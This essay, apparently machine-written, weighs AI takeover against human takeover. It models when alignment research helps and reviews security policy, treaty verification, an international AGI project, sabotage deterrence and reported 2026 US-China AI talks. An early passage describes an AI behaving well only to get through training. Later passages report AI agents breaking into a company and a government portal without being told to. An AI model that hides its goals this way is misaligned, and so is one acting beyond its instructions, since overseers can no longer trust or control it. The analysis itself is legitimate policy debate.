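In the LessWrong debate over *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, the most important reply is that Davidson may be right if alignment is easy and wrong if it is hard. If it is hard, an AI may behave well just to get through training, whatever its goals. Its good behaviour is then weak evidence of what it would do with absolute power. A reader who already expects alignment to be hard would not change that view on learning that an AI had taken over.

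Another reply is that an AI takeover is much more likely than a human dictator to kill everyone, since hardly any competent human wants human extinction. A critic answered that no human has ever had enough power to show what they would do with it, because even conquerors needed other people's cooperation, and that a dictator who could replace everyone with machines might kill nearly all of them. The first writer thought the difference was still enormous, because a society with survivors can recover from a terrible ruler. That seems right if the ruler dies or can be removed, but advanced AI might make both less likely.

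One contributor pointed out that the relevant comparison is between a world that only just solves alignment and one that only just fails to. An AI that narrowly escaped control might keep some human values, which strengthens Davidson's case. Another contributor read the note and thought human takeover would probably be better than AI takeover, but was very uncertain.

People also disagree about what sort of person would take over. A contributor to *How to make the future better* thinks that taking power with AI may require less political manoeuvring and more technical foresight than it used to, so the winner's values might not be worse than average. But they have a low opinion of average human values, so this is only mildly reassuring.

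#### Whether a human takeover could prevent something worse

Davidson argues that preventing AI-enabled coups deserves more attention even if a human takeover is only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, because few people work on it. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* concluded from that figure that a human takeover is an improvement whenever the chance of an AI takeover is above 10%. This assumes that an AI takeover would destroy all of the future's value, that a human takeover would destroy 10% of it, and that a human takeover would prevent an AI takeover by ending the race.

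The best answer in the discussion is that the risks of an AI-enabled coup and an AI takeover are connected. Someone who stages a coup with AI has to trust the AI, because most people would oppose the plan and the plotter could not safely ask them to supervise the AI. If the AI seizes power for the plotter and then hands it over, alignment was probably going well, and an AI takeover would have been unlikely anyway. If the chance of takeover in such cases was 5%, the plotter would give up 10% of the future's value to avoid an expected loss of 5%. A coup could also fail to stop the international race, or leave a human in charge only until the AI no longer needed one.

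### When alignment research helps

A small calculation combines these arguments. Let *t* be the chance that a leader with a controllable system uses it to seize power. Let *k* be how bad a human takeover is compared with an AI takeover, so that *k* = 1 means they are equally bad. If alignment research removes one percentage point of AI takeover risk, it adds *t* points of human takeover risk, because the leader now has a system that works. The research does more good than harm if

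*t* × *k* < 1

The research helps even under a leader who is certain to seize power, if a human takeover is less bad than an AI takeover. If a human takeover is twice as bad, the research does harm under any leader who is more likely than not to seize power.

Researchers publish before anyone knows who will lead, so the average *t* matters most. Suppose the favoured actor has a 60% chance of leading and a 5% chance of seizing power, and the disfavoured actor has a 50% chance of seizing power. The average is 23%, so alignment research is harmful overall only if a human takeover is more than about 4.3 times as bad as an AI takeover. If the research removes twice as much takeover risk under the disfavoured actor, because that actor is careless, the threshold falls to about 3.3. Davidson's note does not claim that a human takeover is close to 3.3 times as bad.

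On these numbers, alignment research passes the test on average, though it can fail for a particular leader. Audits, checks for secret loyalties and whistleblower protection lower *t*, which strengthens the case for alignment research. These measures are therefore worth more alongside alignment research than on their own.

### Safety work that makes models more useful

Reinforcement learning from human feedback began partly as safety research, and OpenAI later used it to turn a text predictor into ChatGPT, which helped start the current boom. A technique that makes models do what people want usually makes them easier to sell, and the revenue pays for more computing power.

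The earlier model of racing and copying gives a rough estimate of how much preparation time is lost when a published safety technique also makes models more capable. In its base case, the leader gained 15 points a year and reached the dangerous level in 40 months, four months before the rival. If the technique adds one point a year to each side's own progress, the leader arrives after 37.5 months and the rival after about 41. The lead hardly changes, but everyone has two and a half months less to prepare. If the technique lowers the chance of catastrophe by five percentage points, it is worth having unless those months would have lowered it by more.

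Commercially useful safety methods also have an advantage for someone who cannot choose the leader. A racing company will adopt methods that improve its products and skip those that make them worse, so the most widely used methods are likely to have some commercial value. Without a law, these are the only ones likely to reach a careless leader. The worst candidates for publication are techniques that add a lot of capability and only a little safety. Other work, such as finding out whether a model has hidden aims, adds less capability, and regulators would probably have to make careless companies use it.

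Secrecy would avoid some of the acceleration, but it would also reduce the safety benefit. On the 2024 blogger's figures for a race between the United States and China, a technique that lowers the risk of catastrophe by five points under either leader is worth 0.044 if its inventors publish it and 0.025 if only the American project has it. Classifying it loses more than two-fifths of the benefit because the disfavoured leader remains as dangerous as before. There are good reasons to keep some safety work private, such as details of monitoring flaws that an AI or an intruder could exploit, but those reasons do not apply to general methods for making systems safe.

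### Security and access

Better security for model weights slows copying, which helps the leader keep its lead however it uses the time. Forethought adds that a country worried about theft cannot fully count on its lead, because a rival might steal most of it overnight. Good security makes the lead more dependable, which reduces the pressure to race. A careful leader could use much of the longer lead for safety work, but a tyrant could use it to make sure that nobody ever caught up.

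Someone who steals a company's model weights could also become the leader. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion considered a company that refuses, for safety reasons, to use its models for AI research but fails to protect their weights. The contributor argued that anyone able and willing to steal the weights would come from a group that specialises in breaking into companies or governments, and expected the typical result to be worse than the typical AI takeover. Anthropic's 14-day limit on using its newest models for capability research has the same weakness if a thief could use them on the first day.

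Whether security is good therefore depends on who leads and when. While several developers are close together and none dominates, it keeps dangerous models away from criminals and careless states, which helps under any likely leader. After one disfavoured actor has taken control, the same protections could prevent anyone from resisting. Nobody can design security that works only for the right people, but developers can separate two kinds. Measures that stop outsiders from copying the weights protect the lead, while measures that stop insiders from secretly altering the training protect everyone from the leader and are useful whoever wins. Research that makes strong security cheaper is also more neutral than a government programme that protects a single company, because every developer can use the results.

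Pooling computing power in a single merged project is harder to defend as leader-neutral, because whoever captures the project gets all its chips. Forethought has seen no plan with checks strong enough to constrain such a project once it has become extremely powerful. Pooling the same chips for safety tests shared by many developers would be much closer to neutral.

Requiring the leader to give others access to models close to its best has the opposite effect. It shortens a careful leader's lead, which may leave less time for safety, and it gives everyone else some means of resisting a bad leader. It also gives more people models they could misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see the same tension in open-weight models, which help independent safety researchers and spread power but make dangerous uses harder to prevent.

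Paid access spreads power less than it seems to, because the seller can end it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* cites a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of companies' use of language models through paid interfaces, so a failure at one of them could disrupt many businesses at once. Access can disappear quickly, as it did when the June order led Anthropic to block its newest models for everyone. A customer who holds a copy of the weights cannot lose access this way.

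An access rule could apply only when the leader is more than a certain distance ahead. A careful leader with a modest lead would then still have time to work on safety, and the rule would spread power only once the lead was large enough to threaten everyone else. To measure the gap, regulators would need evaluators who can see unreleased models. They would also have to write the rule before anyone was that far ahead, because afterwards the leader might be able to refuse.

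## Agreements that lower the stakes of who leads

It matters less who wins if the winner gains less from being first and everyone else keeps more. In the earlier example, the outcome is worth 100 points if the favoured actor leads and 40 if its rival does. If the favoured actor has a 60% chance of leading, the average is 76, and lowering that chance by five percentage points lowers the average by three points. An agreement could limit what any leader may do and guarantee something to the others, so that the favoured actor's lead is worth 90 and the rival's 70. The average would then rise to 82, and the same fall in the favoured actor's chance would lower it by only one point.

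Lower stakes could also make the leader more careful. In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, the front team's safety can be at most its lead divided by enmity. Enmity is how much each team minds another one winning. With a lead of 0.3, cutting enmity from 0.5 to 0.3 raises the limit from 0.6 to 1, which is complete safety. A treaty with a believable promise that the loser will stay independent gives each government less reason to fear losing, even if the two still dislike each other.

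### Verified limits on development

Under a verified limit, countries agree not to develop AI beyond some point and let each other check that they comply. Katzke and Futerman describe the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma. They think a verified limit is feasible for superintelligence but would fail for AI in general.

Katzke and Futerman's reasoning starts from a problem that political scientists Coe and Vaynman found in arms control. Inspections must reveal enough to prove that a country is complying, but not so much that they threaten its security. An inspector who confirms that an army lacks one kind of weapon may see which weapons it does have. The problem is smallest when the forbidden technology looks different from the permitted kind and neither the army nor the economy depends on it. Ordinary AI meets neither condition. Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence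 project would meet both, because it would need the very largest data centres, filled with identifiable AI chips, and nobody would be using its product yet.

Satellites can find the construction sites, and whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into the chips could reveal what happens inside. A draft treaty by the research group Forethought shows what inspectors might have to check. A member would need permission to use more than 10^27 calculations to train a model, and would have to show that the training was not giving the model the ability to automate much of AI research.

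The second check is harder because companies also build large data centres to serve ordinary customers. Satellite images can show the building but not whether part of it is running banned experiments. Katzke and Futerman admit that control would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or train with far fewer chips. Better algorithms also let a developer do more below any fixed threshold, which is why the draft allows the threshold to change. Inspectors would probably need access to the research itself, which raises the problem of secrecy again.

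The worse it is to be cheated, the better the inspections must be. Katzke and Futerman's payoffs for the trust dilemma give being cheated a value of 0, so holding back is the better choice if the other side has more than an 11% chance of complying. This fits their view that verification could be far from perfect. But a government that expects being cheated to mean permanent domination might value it at −10, and the chance of compliance would then have to be above 58%. If inspectors had an 80% chance of catching a cheat early enough to return to an ordinary race, that threshold would fall to about 22%.

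Inspectors also have less time to catch a cheat that is ahead. In the earlier model of racing and copying, the leader gains 15 points a year, and the rival starts 5 points behind and gains 9 points a year from its own work. If both have promised to stop and a dangerous capability lies 5 points above the leader's level, a leader that secretly continues reaches it in four months. A cheating rival needs about 12 months, because it must first catch up and then has nobody to copy. An American who would trust a treaty if China were behind might therefore want much faster inspections if China were ahead.

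Some supporters of a treaty would back it with force. Katzke and Futerman mention Yudkowsky's proposal that countries be willing to destroy an illegal data centre by airstrike, but they put more hope in leaders understanding that a race endangers everyone. They consider political will a bigger obstacle than technology.

### A joint international project

Governments could instead build AGI together and divide control of it. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher Will MacAskill gives a detailed design, though he expects many of the details to be wrong. He models it on Intelsat, the international organisation that set up the first global network of communications satellites.

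The project's nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to making advanced chips. MacAskill presumes that Washington would not accept China as a founder, but China could join later. He leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely. Members would stop training frontier models for AI research outside the project, which would hire one or more companies to do the work.

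| Holder | Share of the project |
| --- | --- |
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| All countries in good standing | 10% |
| Later members and companies | 23% |

Votes would be allocated by share, but companies would not vote, so the United States could make most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model and what its AI should be aligned with, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States would therefore have to persuade five other founders, and no decision could pass without its support.

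MacAskill includes two safeguards in case the United States tries to seize the project after building AGI. Leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches for the data centres, and half the computing power would be outside the United States. The project would encrypt the model weights and split them among the founders, if that is technically possible, so that no one could decrypt them unless six of the nine agreed. Its rules should also forbid an AI that is loyal to one country or person. Members would have to replace the arrangement within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

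These safeguards are weaker than they look. If companies bought the whole 23% and nobody voted those shares, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%, just over two-thirds. The founders' consent would then be the only check on major decisions, and the draft treaty at the end of MacAskill's note leaves out that requirement. Encryption mainly protects a stored model, since the project has to decrypt the weights somewhere to run them, and half of its chips would be on American soil. The kill switches would have to work even if American soldiers were guarding the buildings.

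Countries outside the project would be in good standing if they stopped training frontier models and did not attack members. They would get cheap but restricted access to the project's AI, the right to trade in AI products and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. They would also share the 10%, half divided equally between countries and half by population. China has about 17% of the world's people, so its free share would be about 0.9%, though it could buy more. The promise about sovereignty would be worth far more to Beijing than the money, if Beijing believed it. Countries that broke the rules would lose all AI-related trade.

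That penalty works only if the project has the best AI. If China were ahead, it would lose little by being excluded, and the design has no other way to bring it in. The design handles a bad American leader better, because the president would need foreign consent for the most dangerous steps, but he would still run the project day to day.

MacAskill also wants training runs to be perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise be, to put the project decisively ahead. He accepts that this would bring AGI sooner and thinks the extra control is worth it. Someone who expects alignment to take many years should disagree.

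He tentatively favours the idea. He thinks a coalition is less likely than one government to become a dictatorship, and more feasible than a project run by the United Nations, which could stall in the Security Council. He worries about bureaucracy and concentrated power, and is unsure whether well-regulated private companies would do better. Hadshar and Davidson, writing for the same organisation, leaned against merging even the Western projects.

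It is also unclear why Washington would agree. MacAskill suggests that allies could share the cost and guarantee chip supplies, or threaten to withhold the Dutch machines that make advanced chips. He admits such threats are very unlikely today but thinks governments might act differently if they believed superintelligence was close. In the 2024 simulation, trying to bring China into a joint project was worthwhile if the attempt had about a 12% chance of success.

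Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) also describes a less ambitious plan. When AI crossed an agreed threshold, the United States would pause frontier development for a month and convene other countries to draft treaties. A month is short for diplomacy, and the series raises doubts about whether enforcement would work. The plan also depends on the leader being American, since only the United States would pause.

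### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, assume that rivals will not trust each other. They expect a country that sees another approaching dominance in AI to sabotage it. It might begin by spying and secretly damaging training runs, then launch cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally bomb them. If every government expects this, none should try for dominance. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction, and believe it already exists. They propose making it more stable by having governments clarify how they would escalate and by building data centres away from cities.

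Washington could use the threat against a Chinese project, and Beijing could use it against an American one. This appeals to someone who cannot choose the leader, because the actor they favour has some protection even if it falls behind.

Critics doubt that the nuclear comparison holds. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND replied in 2025 that nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, whereas this scheme requires a country to strike first, in time, and successfully. A government that feared sabotage could also spread out and protect its computing power. Abecassis (2025), of Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks deterrence needs a clearer and earlier red line than the proposed one, which is an AI project beginning to improve itself with little human help. By the time a rival could see that happening, it might be too late to act. Peter Wildeford and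 Oscar Delaney argued the same year that mutual sabotage probably won't work, because countries cannot see each other's progress well and an attack may delay a project without ending it.

Deterrence depends heavily on what each government can see of the other, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a strike on the leader's project has a 50% chance of stopping it and a 5% chance of starting a war as bad as being dominated. The strike makes sense only if the attacker believes the project has more than a 10% chance of leading to domination. A leader that thinks its rival puts that chance at 5% will carry on, and if the rival actually puts it at 20%, deterrence fails and the rival attacks the data centres. Katzke and Futerman add that an attacker might persuade itself that a limited strike would lead only to a limited war.

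Sabotage also falls most heavily on projects that are easy to find, so it rewards developers for secrecy rather than for publishing their plans and admitting inspectors. That is the wrong incentive if the goal is a careful leader. Deterrence also does not help when the bad leader is a reckless company in the favoured country, because its competitors cannot lawfully bomb it or break into its computers.

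### Pausing from behind

One side can also slow down without an agreement. People usually suggest that the leader do this, as Anthropic has done for a few weeks, but a leader can slow down only until the next actor catches up.

Another argument is that the laggard should pause first. If it is going to lose anyway, it can at least lose to a leader that has had time to be careful. Once the leader sees that nobody is chasing it, it can slow down too and still win. If the laggard resumes, the leader can speed up again.

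This works only under demanding conditions:

- The laggard has very little chance of catching up, and knows it.
- It would rather live under the leader than see AI take over.
- Coming second has little value, so a slightly weaker superintelligence would not be enough to defend itself with.
- The leader can confirm that the laggard has stopped, and could still win if it restarted.
- The leader believes that a pause would make its system safer.

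Suppose the laggard values its own safe victory at 1, the leader's safe victory at 0.6 and a catastrophe at 0. In a race, the chance of catastrophe is 20% whoever wins. If the laggard pauses and the leader uses the time well, the chance falls to 10%. The laggard should pause if its chance of winning the race is below about 19%. If the leader has only a 50% chance of using the time well, that threshold falls to 9%. If the leader is certain to use the time well but the laggard values the leader's safe victory at only 0.2, the threshold is 3%. A leader that wants its rival to pause therefore has a strong reason to promise generous treatment and make the promise hard to break.

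The conditions don't hold today. Chris McGuire, a former US national security official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up. American companies overtake each other within weeks, and because there are several of them, every company except the leader would have to pause. Racing harder would give the laggard less hope of catching up, but it would also make the world more dangerous if the laggard did not give up. The argument is therefore a plan for when one actor is already far ahead, and it does little to justify trying to bring that about.

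Deciding whether to support a pause is hardest for an advocate whose favoured actor is behind. A pause would give up that actor's remaining chance of leading in exchange for a lower risk of losing control of AI. This is a good trade if the advocate merely dislikes the leader, but it may be a bad one if the leader would become a permanent tyrant.

### The proposals and talks of 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps towards slower development. He said he had changed his mind about speed because AI had begun to help build its successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to. He feared that a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet within six to 12 months. He saw little value in slowing down in 2023, when researchers could learn little about the dangers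 from such weak models, but he believes that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

The open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which his essay links to, puts pressure on companies but gives no one the right to enforce it. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, also comes from outside government and binds nobody. The table shows what the main moves require.

| Move | Who accepted it | What it requires |
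| --- | --- | --- |
| Amodei's first step, evaluators inside companies | Anthropic and OpenAI | Continuing access like an employee's for outside evaluators |
| His second step, coordination among companies in democracies | A proposal | Common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress |
| His third step, coordination with authoritarian governments | A proposal | An attempt at agreement, with verification |
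| White House accord, September | Trump and six companies | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, all voluntary |
| US-China incident channel, September | Both governments | A way to warn each other, with no published trigger |
| Shenzhen understanding, November | Trump and Xi | Human involvement in military decisions, and "joint guardrails" still to be negotiated |

Only the first step has changed much so far. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and Amodei compares the limits in his second step to ones that legislation could later require. His November essay lists five elements for such a law, including speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Companies cannot simply agree to go slower, because some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support.

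Altman and Musk both supported Amodei's call to slow down. But according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. A company that only withheld capabilities would keep its technical lead.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, covers internal controls and outside auditing, the Associated Press reported that month. It applies to careful and careless American companies alike, which is useful to someone who cannot choose which of them leads. But NDTV Profit described it as legally unenforceable, so a careless company could ignore it without legal penalty.

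Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to start talks on AI between their governments, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that in September they added the incident channel and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, Scott Bessent wanted the next round to reduce misunderstandings, set shared methods for testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control, and create a direct way to raise the alarm.

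Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. This goes further than Xi's 2024 agreement with Biden, which covered only the decision to fire nuclear weapons. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi wanted closer coordination to keep AI under human control. Trump announced joint guardrails the next day, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not describe them or give a timetable. Even a promise without details is a change for Trump, who had previously insisted that regulation would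 help China win.

None of this limits how fast either country develops AI. The most practical part is the incident channel, which could keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese network without being told to, Beijing might suspect the sabotage that the deterrence theorists describe. VOA reports that Australia has already traced a breach of a government health portal to an OpenAI agent.

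The channel is not ready for that. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reported in September that the channel had no start date. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, public statements still did not specify who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then need a common threshold for warning each other. McGuire thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship can support. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade,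 tech disputes linger*.

### Frozen rankings and rewarded cheats

The most common Chinese objection is that an agreement to slow down would keep the United States ahead for good. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the state-run Global Times describing Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold China back and preserve an American monopoly. Amodei gives this suspicion some support. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants any slowdown to leave China behind and combines it with chip controls and measures against distillation.

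American opponents of a slowdown fear the reverse, that China would use it to catch up. Which fear is right depends on the terms. Stopping everyone at their current level would preserve the ranking, while letting everyone advance to a common ceiling would allow the others to catch up once the leader reached it. In the model used above, a rival four months behind would reach the leader's level in about five months. If controls had widened the lead to 12 months by halving the rival's own progress and slowing its copying, catching up would take about 21 months.

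A ceiling therefore appeals more to China, and a freeze more to the United States. Amodei's combination of a slowdown and tight controls would give the United States more than a year to work on safety, but it offers China very little. The obvious remedy is to offer China access to the technology and a guarantee of sovereignty, as MacAskill's design does. But China seems unlikely to accept a guarantee from a government that also wants to win. It might accept a ceiling for its own safety if its leaders came to share Amodei's fears.

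The other objection is that only honest countries would slow down, which is the strongest argument against an unverified promise. The Soviet Union built its enormous biological weapons programme after the United States had given up its own. The objection is weaker when there are inspections, because a country could also race secretly without a treaty, and then nobody would be looking. The treaty adds to the danger only because the honest side has stopped racing.

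The honest side can reduce that danger by keeping its chips, staff and research plans ready, so that it could resume as soon as inspectors found a violation. But a country that can restart within weeks can break the agreement just as quickly. Dismantling data centres would make a breakout much harder, but it would also leave an honest country with less computing power if the other side had hidden some of its data centres.
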